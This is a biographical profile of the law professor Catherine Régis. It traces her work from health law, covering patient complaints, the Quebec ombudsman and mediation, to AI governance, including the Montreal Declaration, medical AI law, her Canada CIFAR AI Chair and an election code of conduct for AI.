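# Catherine Régis: from health law scholar to Canada CIFAR AI Chair

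## Legal training and career in health law

Catherine Régis is a full professor of law at Université de Montréal. She built her career in health law and now works mainly on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and practices that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. She holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and co-directs the research program of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to *Catherine Régis*, a profile from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs Canada's national AI research strategy. She is also an associate academic member of Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, and a director at IVADO, a Montréal-based consortium of five universities for AI research, training and knowledge transfer.

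Régis came from the field of health law and policy, which covers the laws and public rules governing patients, health professionals, care institutions and the allocation of care. Her first articles ranged widely across the field. The earliest entries in the Canada Research Chair's *Publications*, from 2001 and 2002, are on animal-to-human transplants and medical marijuana. Over the next few years, she narrowed her focus to what people can do when the public system refuses or delays their care, or treats them badly, and whether anyone has to explain the decision.

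### From the Quebec bar to a Toronto doctorate

Régis took her first law degree at Université de Montréal and joined the Quebec bar in 1999. She then took a master's degree in health law at Université de Sherbrooke, a certificate in clinical ethics at the University of Geneva and a doctorate in law at the University of Toronto. *Chairholder*, her biography on the website of the Canada Research Chair in Collaborative Culture in Health Law and Policy, which she later held, lists them in this order. It gives no years for the degrees or the certificate.

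In her doctoral thesis, Régis examined which ways of resolving conflicts work best when Canadians dispute access to health care. She cites it as *Mind over Matter*, dated 2008, in *The Accountability Challenge in Health Care* (2014). Her supervisor was Colleen Flood, a scholar of health law and policy who had become dean of law at Queen's University by 2024 (Glynn, *Colleen Flood and Jane Philpott on the principle of accessibility*, 2024). Flood and Régis later wrote together on AI in health care.

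Some of the thesis's argument also appears in her articles. Régis uses "conflict resolution mechanisms" to mean courts, administrative tribunals, ombudsmen and complaint procedures. She repeatedly argues that these are among the most effective ways of giving patients and citizens a say in how the health system runs, and relatively easy to set up, and she cites her doctoral work for the fuller case. The usual alternative is to put members of the public on hospital boards and user committees. Régis thinks this mostly attracts people who already belong to a union or a campaigning group, because an ordinary citizen gives up a lot of time for very little influence. Making a complaint is less demanding, since people do it when they have a problem and take it to a neutral body.

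Régis once worked as a lawyer for the Conseil pour la protection des malades, a patients' rights group in Quebec. She helped patients draft complaints, including one about residents having to eat lunch between 10:30 and 11:15 because the employees started their own lunch at 11:30. Small cases like this one recur in her academic writing, and they help explain why she has never treated access to care as only a matter of waiting times and budgets.

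### Sherbrooke, and the question of who decides

By 2008 Régis was a professor at Université de Sherbrooke, where she directed the graduate programs in health law and policy until 2012. In 2008 she published a French-language article in the McGill Journal of Law and Health on accountability in allocating health resources. It is the fullest account in her early work of what she thought was wrong with the health system.

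Régis starts from a gap in the federal Canada Health Act, which never defines "medically necessary." Canada's provinces run their own health systems, but to receive federal money under the Act they must meet five criteria, one of which requires them to insure medically necessary hospital and physician services. The provinces decide what the phrase covers, partly through negotiations between medical associations and government delegates over doctors' fees. The services that are assigned a fee become the ones the public pays for. New treatments and technologies must be funded from whatever the fee increases leave in the health budget.

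Hardly anyone outside those talks can find out how the choices are made. Régis reports that a University of Toronto team asked provincial governments for the minutes of the meetings where services are added to or removed from the list. The governments refused, saying that disclosure might damage federal–provincial relations and reveal confidential information. Régis made her own inquiries and was referred to people in the ministry, the medical associations and the Collège des médecins, the doctors' professional body, but none of them could answer her. She adds that medical associations may have an interest in keeping lucrative services on the list when better ones exist. She acknowledges that she has no data showing this happens, but objects to the appearance of a conflict of interest, which she thinks is enough to erode public trust.

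Individual doctors also allocate care when they rank patients on a waiting list. These decisions look like clinical judgements and doctors make them one patient at a time, so the rationing stays invisible both politically and legally.

Régis's remedy is accountability, by which she means that decision-makers must justify their decisions and face consequences if the justification is unsatisfactory. Elections do this badly, since people vote on the broad direction of health policy and hardly ever on whether the public plan should cover a given therapy. Courts seem much better suited because they can make a government give reasons, and can strike down a law or award compensation.

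Canadian courts had rarely ordered governments to fund health services. Régis cites the legal scholar Donna Greschner, who counted 33 constitutional challenges to public policies affecting health costs between 1985 and 2002. Only one demand for public funding of a service succeeded. In *Eldridge* (1997), the Supreme Court ordered British Columbia to provide sign-language interpreters in its hospitals.

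Her main example is *Auton*, a 2004 case in which parents of autistic children argued that British Columbia discriminated by refusing to pay for Lovaas therapy, a contested behavioural treatment. Régis reads the Supreme Court's decision as requiring them to show that the province funded treatments of equally uncertain benefit for other groups. Nobody outside the ministry knows what criteria the province applies. This secrecy gave the families a reason to sue, but it also prevented them from assembling that proof and made the case nearly impossible to win. Régis, following Flood, thinks the judges missed a chance to tell governments to set out clear and fair principles for what they fund.

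This is a strong argument about *Auton*, but the tally of 33 cases supports it less well, because counting victories measures only the second of her two requirements. A government that wins in court has still had to defend its choice in public, and Régis says that forcing an explanation need not mean forcing a change. The article leaves open how much explanation the losing cases produced. She also accepts that judges should not substitute their own view for a hard political choice, and that going to court will always be too difficult for most patients. For both reasons, she wants the courts to be a last resort, with a more accessible option available first.

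### Apologies, mediation and the health ombudsman

Part of what she had in mind was mediation, in which a neutral third party helps people in a dispute reach their own settlement. Régis is an accredited mediator. With Jean Poitras, she published a French article on the psychological and legal aspects of apologies in medical mediation in 2003 and an English one, "Healthcare Mediation and the Need for Apologies", in 2010. In her 2014 article, she draws on the English article to support the point that how staff treat patients may matter to them as much as the care itself. She also writes that after something goes wrong, patients want to understand what happened, to receive an apology or some recognition of how the incident affected their lives, and to be assured that it will not happen again. Courts are poorly suited to providing these, given their mandate and procedure.

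The 2014 article discusses the institution she had recommended at the end of the 2008 article. Quebec's general ombudsman, the Protecteur du citoyen, has a specific mandate over health and social services. At the time, no other province's ombudsman had such a mandate on that scale. A patient complains first to a commissioner inside the hospital or care home and, if still dissatisfied, can go to the ombudsman. The ombudsman can also open an inquiry without a complaint and can demand documents and explanations, but can only recommend a remedy. The institution has thirty days to say what it will do or why it will do nothing. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the ombudsman can take the matter to the government or the National Assembly.

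Régis tests this arrangement against her two requirements at three levels:

- political accountability, between governments and citizens
- managerial accountability, for running services effectively and efficiently
- professional accountability, between health workers and patients

Justification rates well at all three. The office took 1,186 health complaints in 2012, from relatives as well as patients, so it hears from a far wider public than any court does. It can also weigh ethical codes, scientific evidence and a patient's needs alongside the law.

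The weak point is what happens after the ombudsman makes a recommendation. By the ombudsman's figures, 93 per cent of institutions that received recommendations in 2004–2005 followed up as required, and about 98 per cent did in 2012–2013. These rates are high, but Régis's examples suggest that the failures cluster where a recommendation is expensive or goes against habit. The province changed its travel policy for patients within a year of the ombudsman's opinion, but the results of a recommendation on home care, a much larger undertaking, fell well short of what the ombudsman had hoped for. In a case that Régis followed as a lawyer, the ombudsman recommended that public long-term care homes stop charging residents extra for incontinence diapers. The process ran for more than a year, and the home concerned had still not complied when she left the patients' group.

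Régis argues against giving the ombudsman binding powers. An office that could issue orders would have to behave more like a court, and would lose the informality that lets it try mediation in one case and fact-finding in another. Staff would also have more to fear from it. Under the existing rules, nobody can use what they disclose during a complaint in later court proceedings, which makes it easier for them to admit what went wrong. In a footnote, she also objects that an unelected official with binding powers might end up governing a key public program. She would rather build up the office's moral authority through its independence, public profile and fair procedure, and leave binding orders to the courts.

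The main question is whether moral authority is enough for the expensive cases, and the article does not settle it. Régis studied a year of the ombudsman's anonymised decisions under a confidentiality agreement, so she can describe them only in general terms and readers cannot examine them. The complaint process does not cover private clinics. Complaints about doctors, dentists and pharmacists follow a separate route, so the process also leaves out many of the people whose discretion had worried her in 2008. She is suitably cautious in concluding that the institution has an "interesting, yet not fully realized" potential.

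Régis sat on the Quebec government's public health ethics committee until 2007 and on the Consultation Forum of the province's Health and Welfare Commissioner until 2011. The forum brings members of the public and experts together to deliberate on health policy. In the McGill Journal of Law and Health article, she had welcomed it as a channel for citizens' views but reserved judgement on how much it would influence policy.

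### Montréal and the Canada Research Chair

Régis had moved from Sherbrooke to Université de Montréal by the time she signed the ombudsman article, as a professor there and the holder of a Canada Research Chair. These chairs are research professorships at Canadian universities that the federal government funds for fixed, renewable terms. In 2014 she called hers a chair in "Health Law and Policy", and its full title on later pages is the Canada Research Chair in Collaborative Culture in Health Law and Policy.

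According to the Canada Research Chair's *Presentation*, research under the Chair sought to understand why collaboration in health systems is difficult, on the premise that the viability of those systems depends on it. The basic research looked for factors that encourage or inhibit cooperation, so that governments could design rules with them in mind. The applied research used the resulting models in particular settings, including public–private partnerships for funding and providing care, conflict prevention, and relations between professions, institutions and levels of government.

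In practice, much of this continued her earlier work. The 2017 list in the Canada Research Chair's *Research Projects* includes an evaluation of Quebec's complaints system, a comparison of patient complaints in France and Quebec, and a study of health mediation in France and Canada. Another project, led by the health policy researcher Jean-Louis Denis, examined how doctors' pay relates to the way clinical services are run, a subject close to the fee negotiations she had criticised in 2008. A study of how the World Health Organization's norms affect domestic law was a newer direction for her.

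The same list dates the first grant for her Canada Research Chair from 2013 to 2019, and CIFAR dates her full term from 2013 to 2024. Some later biographies still describe her as holding the chair. The English version of Mila's *Catherine Régis*, for example, lists it alongside the IVADO post she took up in January 2024.

At Montréal she also co-founded the research group H-POD (Health Hub – Politics, Organizations and Law), according to her author page at the Canadian policy magazine *Policy Options*. Her Justicia biography, last updated in October 2019, lists her as the group's co-director. By then the order of her interests had changed. The biography lists the regulation of digital innovation in health, "particularly artificial intelligence", first, ahead of the governance of health systems.

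## How her work moved from health law to artificial intelligence

In *Inspiring women in AI*, an interview with the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, Régis says her interest in AI began when she helped create the Montreal Declaration of 2018, a statement of ethical principles for AI that experts drafted after public consultation. Her publication list on the website of the Canada Research Chair suggests a broader interest that began earlier, as she was writing about technology in health care by 2015.

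The titles of her publications support her memory as far as AI is concerned, though titles are only a rough guide to what an author was thinking about. In 2015 she wrote short online pieces with Vincent Gautrais, a professor of information technology law at Université de Montréal, and Antoine Guilmain. One was about whether technology means better health services, and another was about the "technological shift" they thought the health system needed. With Guilmain alone she wrote about games in health care. None of these titles mentions AI. The earliest listed piece whose title does is a 2018 article in *The Conversation* on how AI would transform health systems, and work on the Declaration was under way by then. The interview leaves out that she had already written about new technology in health care for several years before she came to the Declaration, much of it from the standpoint of a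 mediator.

### Preventing conflict over new technology

The mediator's standpoint is clearest in *L'avenir de la résolution des conflits* (2016), an Ottawa Law Review article on the future of conflict resolution when health systems adopt new technologies. Régis argues that people who bring technology into health care should work to prevent disputes and rely less on resolving them afterwards.

Her example is the Dossier de santé du Québec, the project to computerise the province's health network. She uses it to link conflict between the participants, the project's success in meeting its contractual goals, and the participants' failure to discuss how they would work together. A contract can specify what each side must deliver without helping them when problems arise.

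Her remedy is partnering, a method for building a working relationship between the people involved in a project and maintaining it until the project ends. The participants agree on how they will communicate and on a fair and flexible way to share risks, and they keep checking how the relationship is going. If linking new software to hospital records takes twice as long as expected, for example, the supplier and the health authority are less likely to argue about who pays because they have already agreed how to share unexpected costs. Régis recommends partnering especially for complex projects and for those whose risks change or are poorly understood. It is routine in construction and engineering but rare in health care.

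Much of this comes from her earlier research. Like mediation and the health ombudsman, partnering is meant to keep people out of court, but it starts before anything has gone wrong. She had also contributed a chapter on partnering to a 2015 handbook on alternative dispute resolution, so she already knew the method she was applying to a new kind of project. She returned to the subject in *Integrating Emerging Technologies in Health Care* (2018), an article on conflict prevention.

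The Quebec example is suggestive, but large computer projects run into trouble for many reasons, and one case can't show whether poor collaboration caused the difficulties or resulted from them. Partnering also mainly serves the people running the project. Patients have a lot at stake in a system that holds their records, but it isn't clear how they would take part, which is a surprising gap given that Régis's earlier work was mostly about giving patients a say.

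### Writing the Montreal Declaration

The Declaration addressed technology from the public's perspective. Université de Montréal launched the project on November 3, 2017. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the university, started it and chaired its scientific committee, according to his profile on the OECD's AI policy website.

Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* describes how the declaration was developed. Experts in ethics, law, public policy and AI first proposed seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The organisers then held 15 workshops over three months with more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders. After an introduction to AI and its ethical problems, participants split into groups of five to eight, each with a facilitator, and discussed a scenario set in 2025. The scenarios covered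 education, health, smart cities, justice and work. Each group had to turn its concerns into recommendations for Quebec.

One health scenario concerned Soline, an elderly woman with dementia who lives at home with a robot called Vigilo. The robot tracks her condition, prepares her pills and talks with her, and her family can look at all of its data at any time. Participants asked whether handing her care to a robot relieves her family and medical staff of responsibility, and whether she really wants her family to know everything about her. The university chose to publish this table's proposal that research programs should support open-source algorithms to lower costs and increase transparency, a sensible idea that doesn't answer either question.

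By the end, the seven values had become ten principles. Justice and knowledge were no longer headings, and solidarity, equity, inclusion, caution and environmental sustainability had been added.

The scientific committee's job was to write the text, drawing on the workshops and on discussions with experts and people working in AI. Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) credits 18 people with the writing, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Régis and Gautrais are the only law professors among them, and Régis is listed as a health law chair. The university does not list her among those who ran the workshops or worked on the recommendations. The credits don't show who wrote each clause, so it is hard to judge how much of the text reflects her views.

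The university wanted the recommendations to have "strong democratic legitimacy". The process provided only some, because experts chose the starting values and wrote the final text, and the 500 participants included experts and stakeholders as well as citizens. Régis had criticised hospital boards and user committees for attracting people who were already organised. Attending a workshop takes much less time than serving on a committee, which may have helped attract other people, but the total doesn't show how many ordinary citizens came.

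One part of the Declaration, whoever drafted it, closely resembles what Régis had asked of governments in 2008. Under the Declaration, people should be able to get a justification, in language they understand, for an AI system's decision that affects their life, quality of life or reputation. The justification should take the form people would demand from a human making the same kind of decision. The Declaration is much weaker on the other half of her idea of accountability, consequences for inadequate reasons, because it is a guidance document for anyone who wishes to take part in responsible AI development.

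### Bringing the principles to the health professions

In some of her next projects, she looked for institutions that could put such principles into practice. In 2019 she and Cécile Petitgand published an article in a French health law journal on ethical principles and legal rules for AI in health, with the Declaration as their example. The same year, researchers at Université de Montréal began working with Quebec's professional orders, which license and discipline members of professions such as medicine and pharmacy. The Conseil interprofessionnel du Québec (2019), which brings together the province's 46 orders, had already signed the Declaration. It expected AI to have many effects on the 225,000 professionals in health and human relations, who belong to 29 of the orders.

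Her main collaborator on this subject was Marco Laverdière, the secretary and director general of Quebec's order of optometrists. Before either wrote about AI, they examined conflicts between health professions, and the challenge these posed for Quebec's system of professional regulation, in a 2016 chapter. In articles for *The Conversation* in 2021 and *Policy Options* in 2022, they asked how professional orders could regulate AI.

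The result was a prototype code of ethics, presented on the Declaration's website in January 2023 as *Health Professionals and AI* (2023). The code takes its principles from the Declaration and its priorities from the orders. Laverdière and Régis (2023) begin by asking which authorities are responsible for AI in health care in Canada and Quebec, and give particular attention to the orders.

An advantage of working through the orders is that they can discipline their own members, including the doctors, dentists and pharmacists whom the ombudsman's complaint process leaves out. A code of ethics could therefore set consequences for breaking principles that the Declaration states without any. But a prototype binds nobody until an order adopts its terms. Even then, the terms would apply only to the professional using the software, not to the company that made it or the hospital that bought it.

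Régis, Gabrielle Beetz and eight colleagues wrote *Aspects juridiques de l'IA en santé* (2022), a report on the legal aspects of AI in health, for the strategic planning branch of Quebec's health ministry. They wrote it as a working group of OBVIA, a Quebec research network on the social effects of AI and digital technology.

Rules for AI tools matter little if doctors won't use them. In 2020 Petitgand, Aude Motulsky, Jean-Louis Denis and Régis published a study of what stops physicians from adopting an AI-based decision support system in emergency care. Such a system gives staff information or advice about a patient while they decide what to do. Devin Singh, a physician and computer scientist at the SickKids hospital, describes another such system in *La fusion du droit et de la science*, a report on law, AI and health care. The system identifies children in the emergency department who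 need X-rays, so that they can get them sooner.

The 2020 study is qualitative and interpretive, examining how people understand their situation. This approach can uncover reasons for resistance that a survey would miss, but it can't establish how common they are among emergency physicians. The study also returns to a problem from the 2016 article on a smaller scale, looking at difficulties between a doctor and a piece of software rather than between the participants in a project.

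### Machine MD and the law of a single tool

The most detailed of her health AI projects goes tool by tool. In 2023 CIFAR published four case studies under the title *Machine MD: Law and Ethics of Health-Related A.I.* They cover:

- the OR Black Box, a recording system for operating rooms
- the Suicide Artificial Intelligence Prediction Heuristic, a tool for predicting suicide risk
- digital twins, which are computer models of individual patients
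- cardiac arrest prediction

Régis and Flood are among five authors named on all four reports, alongside specialists who vary by subject. According to Chaire santé (2023), the news page of her Canada Research Chair, the last three reports came out of events that CIFAR hosted with a project on how to regulate AI in health care. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, a federal agency, funded that project.

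The Declaration's principles help to set out the many legal questions that a program for predicting cardiac arrest can raise, starting with those about data. Such a program has to learn from the records of earlier patients. The Declaration would give people extensive control over how others collect and use their personal data, and would leave them free to donate it to research. A hospital therefore has to decide whether it needs consent from every past patient. If it does, the people who refuse may differ medically from those who agree, and the program may then work badly for patients like them. That could conflict with the Declaration's rule that AI systems must not create or reproduce discrimination.

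The next problem is who decides what to do when the program raises an alarm. The Declaration requires a human to make the final decision in matters affecting a person's life, "where time and circumstance permit". An impending cardiac arrest may leave very little time, so the exception could remove this requirement in the very cases the hospital bought the program for. The doctor can also make a mistake by ignoring a correct alarm or by treating a patient because of a false one. To judge either mistake, a court would have to decide how far a careful doctor should have trusted the program, and there is little established practice to go by when the tool is new.

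The Declaration is least satisfactory on liability. It states that only human beings can be responsible for decisions that follow from an AI system's recommendations, but also that when a reliable system causes harm while being used as intended, it is unreasonable to blame the people who developed or used it. The glossary puts the reliability of a system between 51 and 100 per cent, meaning better than chance. Read literally, these clauses could leave a patient with nobody to hold responsible for an error by a program that is right only six times in ten. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and a court would be unlikely to accept it. But the problem shows why ethical principles can't replace legal rules on negligence and product safety, and why lawyers had work to do after 2018.

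### The World Health Organization and international norms

Another line of her health law research may have led her towards global AI governance. Régis has studied the effect of World Health Organization (WHO) norms in individual countries. These norms include guidelines and recommendations that governments are mostly free to ignore. She and Florian Kastler compared their effect in Canada and France, and in 2018 they published an article on how the WHO could improve its strategy for setting norms. In 2021, Régis and five colleagues compared how far countries had complied with WHO norms during the pandemic. A quantitative report on the WHO's leadership in setting norms followed in 2025.

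The WHO raises the same problem as the ombudsman on a much larger scale, because it also depends heavily on recommendations. In Quebec, Régis could cite the share of institutions that followed up on the ombudsman's recommendations, but the WHO's influence is harder to measure. A government may follow a norm without mentioning it, or copy it into law and then do nothing. Régis and her co-authors wrote a 2024 article in the WHO's *Bulletin* about the difficulties of evaluating the effect of its norms.

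Governing AI through international declarations and voluntary codes involves the same difficulty. Régis had begun to connect the two subjects by 2021. That year she co-wrote a post on the WHO's view of AI governance. She also published a chapter with Lyse Langlois, another member of the Declaration's scientific team, on the role of ethical charters in building an international framework for AI.

In *Inspiring women in AI*, Régis attributes her international turn to co-chairing a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, which she says made her realise how much international relations and scientific diplomacy matter to AI governance. She doesn't mention the WHO. Given the dates and subjects, the WHO research probably prepared her for this work, but we can't tell from them whether it was her reason for taking it up.

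### Her current work on AI in health care

Health is now one of several subjects in Régis's AI research. When asked about her current projects, she first mentions global governance, responsible AI and human rights, then a policy brief on protecting elections. She says she still devotes an important share of her research time to AI in the health sector. In 2025 she published "High-Reward, High-Risk Technologies?", an ethical and legal account of AI development in health care, in *BMC Medical Ethics*. IVADO's profile of her lists the paper as independent research, separate from her policy work for the consortium.

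Régis has also continued to work with Flood. They wrote a chapter on AI and health law for *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Canada* and have worked together on an edited volume about regulating AI in health care. The volume may not have appeared yet, since IVADO's profile of Régis, which refers to press coverage from March 2026, lists two of her recent books but not this one.

With a colleague at the University of Bristol, Régis is studying how AI will change the medical profession. They distinguish automation, in which doctors delegate a task to AI, from augmentation, in which doctors and AI work on it together. She hopes augmentation can reduce long-standing gender and racial biases in medical decisions. That will depend on how the system is built, since a program trained on biased decisions may repeat the bias, and a doctor who trusts the program may not notice.

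She is also writing a book with a colleague at Oxford about AI, power and patients, a combination she thinks legal and policy scholars have explored too little. The subject is close to the one she started with as a lawyer for a patients' group.

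## The Canada CIFAR AI Chair and her posts at Mila, the university and IVADO

Régis became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair on April 27, 2023, and health care still had a prominent place in CIFAR's description of her research. In *Canada’s AI leadership strengthened through new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*, Sandusky (2023) introduces her as a specialist in health law and policy and in innovation law, who mostly studies how best to regulate AI nationally and internationally. Sandusky adds that she is especially interested in norms for the health sector that would make AI accessible and safe for patients and professionals.

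CIFAR appointed eight new chairs that day, and Régis was the only legal scholar among them. The others develop AI systems or tools for analysing data. She still held her Canada Research Chair at the time.

### What the chair is and what it pays for

A Canada CIFAR AI Chair gives a professor at a Canadian university five years of research funding. Each holder is affiliated with one of three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal or the Vector Institute in Toronto. The program began in 2017 to recruit leading AI researchers to Canada and keep those already there. The federal government funds it and CIFAR runs it.

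Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors* that the chairs help universities and institutes pay for faculty and their labs. They also support graduate students and postdoctoral fellows. In May 2026 CIFAR announced $24 million for 42 new and renewed chairs, an average of about $571,000 each, or $114,000 a year. Individual awards may differ considerably from the average, and CIFAR's announcement of Régis's appointment does not include the amount of her award.

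CIFAR explains renewals more clearly than first appointments. A panel reviewed the holders' accomplishments and leadership before the first renewals. Sandusky says only that the new chairs are internationally recognised for excellence in their fields and will advance the program's priorities, which are health, sustainable energy and the environment, fundamental science, and the responsible use of AI. Régis's work fits two of the four, which may help explain why a program made up mostly of technical researchers appointed a lawyer.

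Her cohort brought the number of chairs to 126. Davidson (2026) reports in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* that there were 143 by May 2026. The federal government has since said it will raise the number to nearly 200 under its new national AI strategy, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*.

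Régis still holds her chair. A five-year term starting in April 2023 would end in spring 2028, which may explain why she was not among the chairs renewed in May 2026. CIFAR lists her among its current chairs, alongside people appointed that May, and an IVADO news release of December 3, 2026 also gives her the title. Elissa Strome, who directs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that all the current chairs had funding until at least March 2027.

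CIFAR calls the chair simply a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, and its 2023 announcement doesn't mention human rights. By December 2023, IVADO was calling it a chair in AI and human rights, and Mila and the University of Ottawa have also used that name. The longer name fits her later work better than the description that came with her appointment, because much of that work has little to do with health care.

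### Membership of Mila

Three of the eight new chairs were at Mila. Mila's announcement lists Derek Nowrouzezahrai of McGill University as a core academic member, Adriana Romero-Soriano of McGill and Meta as a core industry member, and Régis as an associate academic member. The announcement doesn't define these categories, but in practice an associate academic member is a professor who keeps a university post and joins Mila as an affiliated researcher. Régis joined Mila with four other professors from Montréal universities, whose fields included software engineering and computational psychiatry. Mila presented the group as a way to strengthen research across disciplines.

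Mila's directory lists her research topics as deep learning (training neural networks that have many layers) and online learning (normally, updating a model as new data arrive). This is almost certainly a mistake, because her publications on the same page are about WHO norms, digital records in Quebec hospitals, the law and ethics of medical AI, and a program in which people who have had cancer support current patients.

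According to her biography, Régis wants developers and governments to consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system. She also wants to help policymakers share the benefits of AI more fairly between countries, and to inform the rules for its use in systems such as health care and justice.

Her work at Mila includes training. The directory lists two postdoctoral researchers at Université de Montréal, a doctoral student at McGill and a visiting researcher from Umeå University in Sweden. In December 2023 she was scientific director of a summer school on responsible AI and human rights that Mila runs with Université de Montréal. The school takes students and professionals from law, ethics, international policy and machine learning.

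### Associate vice-rector, and the U7+ alliance

From 2021 to 2023 Régis was Université de Montréal's associate vice-rector for strategic planning and responsible digital innovation. Her biographies don't describe her duties. Her work for U7+, an international alliance of more than 50 universities, overlapped with this role in time and subject.

According to IVADO's profile of Régis, she led the alliance's working group on responsible digital innovation and AI from 2020 to 2024, starting before she became associate vice-rector and continuing afterwards. She appears to have shared the job for at least part of that time, since IVADO called her a co-lead in 2023. In 2020 she co-directed a U7+ report, *The Innovative University*, on the role universities should play in digital innovation and AI. She was already working on how institutions outside health care should handle the technology three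 years before CIFAR gave her a chair.

### Directing social innovation and international policy at IVADO

In January 2024 Régis joined IVADO's management in the new position of director of social innovation and international policy. According to IVADO's *Catherine Régis appointed to the new position of Director of Social Innovation* (2023), she would lead the strategy for "knowledge mobilization" (getting research to people who can use it) and build partnerships for responsible innovation. Both tasks are part of an IVADO program on robust, reasoning and responsible AI.

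In the announcement, Régis said she wanted IVADO to lead in putting the principles of the Montreal Declaration and of human rights into practice, to contribute to international AI governance, and to run applied projects that serve everyone's well-being. The first goal is the easiest to check, because it should produce something an organisation can adopt. Her work on elections produced a set of recommendations and then something an organisation could adopt.

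### The brief on AI and elections

Régis leads the Global Policy Briefs on AI series with Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. For the first brief, they brought a group of experts to Rome for a week in December 2024. The seven authors work at universities in Canada, Colombia, Britain, Brazil and France, and most are law professors. They presented the brief in February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris, and it is now available in nine languages. The University of Ottawa lists Régis's CIFAR chair among the funders.

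*AI in the Ballot Box* (Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, 2025) starts with recent elections, and its most solid evidence is from Brazil. In the six months before the October 2024 elections there, researchers at the Digital Forensic Research Lab found at least 75 cases of local politicians or their supporters using AI to make images, audio or video that promoted a candidate or attacked a rival. Five women running for office were victims of deepfake pornography, meaning realistic fake sexual images of real people.

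The Romanian example is weaker. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election over Russian interference. The brief attributes some 85,000 attacks on the electoral authority to Russia, "presumably" with the help of AI, but its only support for AI's role is that AI can help people write malware. Régis and Martin-Bariteau dropped this caution in an open letter in the newspaper La Presse during Canada's 2025 federal campaign. The passage that appears in IVADO's *AI and Elections* (2025) states as fact that attackers used AI against the Romanian systems.

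In Gabon in 2023, recordings appeared online in which two opposition figures allegedly discussed strategy and outside support. The president accused the opposition of stirring up an uprising, and the opposition called the recordings an infamous use of AI. The brief doesn't establish who was right. It uses the case to show how hard it has become for voters to tell whether a recording is real, which is a fair point whether or not these were fake.

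Régis and colleagues propose four actions:

- Governments should update their electoral rules. They should define terms such as "synthetic data", consider banning misleading AI-generated content meant to influence an election, make parties label AI-generated images, audio and video, and settle who is liable for breaches.
- Political parties should adopt a code of conduct on how they use AI.
- Electoral authorities should put an independent team, under judicial oversight, in charge of preventing and responding to disruptions caused by AI. It would write a public response plan, and the authorities would run simulations to test it.
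- Governments should set up a body of experts called the International AI Electoral Trustkeepers, who could help countries detect and counter interference. They should also agree on how to help each other investigate and prosecute it across borders.

The reason for the second action is competition between parties. A party that expects its rivals to use AI aggressively may feel it has to do the same, even if all of them would prefer to hold back. A shared code can prevent this, but only if each party can tell that the others are following it. The brief therefore recommends that parties commit to monitoring and auditing their own use of AI and reviewing it after the election.

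The proposal for Trustkeepers is the least developed. Régis and colleagues suggest building on the United Nations' electoral assistance work or on the network of national AI safety institutes, but they do not specify who would pay or who could call in the experts. A government accused of manipulating its own election would have little reason to invite them.

They acknowledge that AI can also help democracy. During Pakistan's disputed 2024 election, the party of a jailed opposition leader used AI to deliver audio messages to voters. A ban on all AI-generated political speech would have stopped those messages too, which is one reason to limit a ban to misleading content.

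### A code of conduct for Quebec's parties

Régis carried out the second proposal in her own province by writing a code of conduct with Christian Gagné, an AI researcher at Université Laval, and Marc-Antoine Dilhac, who had started the Montreal Declaration. IVADO published it in October 2025 with CEIMIA, a Montréal centre of expertise on responsible AI. The three invited the leadership of five parties to comment, and two of the parties, the Coalition avenir Québec and Québec solidaire, had endorsed the code's principles by the time it came out, according to IVADO (2025).

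IVADO and CEIMIA's *Proposed Code of Conduct for the Use of AI* (2026) groups political parties' commitments under transparency, responsible use, security and governance, and awareness and prevention. Parties agree not to use AI to deceive voters, make deepfakes meant to mislead them or create fake social media accounts. Any chatbot they offer should direct people to official electoral information. They must immediately remove content that breaks the code, and train their candidates, staff and volunteers.

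The rules on targeted messages go further, requiring a party to get voters' consent to use their personal information to target them with AI-generated messages. Anyone who receives such a message should be able to find out, in clear language, the general reasons they received it. Régis had similarly asked health ministries to explain what they would and wouldn't fund.

The code's labelling rule is weaker than the one proposed in the brief. Régis and colleagues wanted parties to label content whenever they used AI in a "non-trivial way". Under the code, parties must identify messages that AI generated and that no human reviewed or approved. A campaign could therefore publish an AI-generated video without this label if a staff member had approved it. The parties also promise to use watermarks or other markers of authenticity, and to help develop a standard label for AI-generated messages. If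 they kept these promises, their labelling would be closer to what the brief proposed.

The code is also weak on enforcement, because it is voluntary and has no penalties. A proposed monitoring group, which would consider how the parties are implementing the principles, replaces the brief's audits and post-election reviews. A party that suspected a rival of cheating could complain publicly, but the code appoints nobody to rule on the complaint.

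The code did win wide political support. IVADO's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that on March 24, 2026, the National Assembly unanimously called on the parties represented there to adhere to it "without delay". On August 24, six weeks before the provincial election, the Liberals and the Parti Québécois joined the two parties that had already formally endorsed it. The Conservatives, who had also been consulted, were not among the four.

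Some parties described the code as stricter than it is. In statements that IVADO (2026) published, the Coalition avenir Québec's director said the party had committed to not using AI during the campaign, and Québec solidaire's spokesperson spoke of all the parties agreeing not to use it for electoral purposes. The code contains no such ban. The Liberals' description was closer to the text. They welcomed the opportunities of AI and asked for its use in politics to be transparent, responsible and secure.

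After the vote on October 5, Pieuvre's *L'IA et les élections* (2026) concluded that AI-generated content had not affected the election in the way people might have feared. This is poor evidence that the code worked, because the article also found no noticeable effect on other recent elections.

### Other work at IVADO

Besides elections, Régis's work covers public administration and cities. In 2026 IVADO and the University of Ottawa's AI + Society Initiative published another global policy brief, *Governing with AI*, with four actions for public administration. Her IVADO profile also lists a 2025 guide to AI for municipalities, and she had earlier co-directed a 2022 report on AI and cities for UN-Habitat and Mila.

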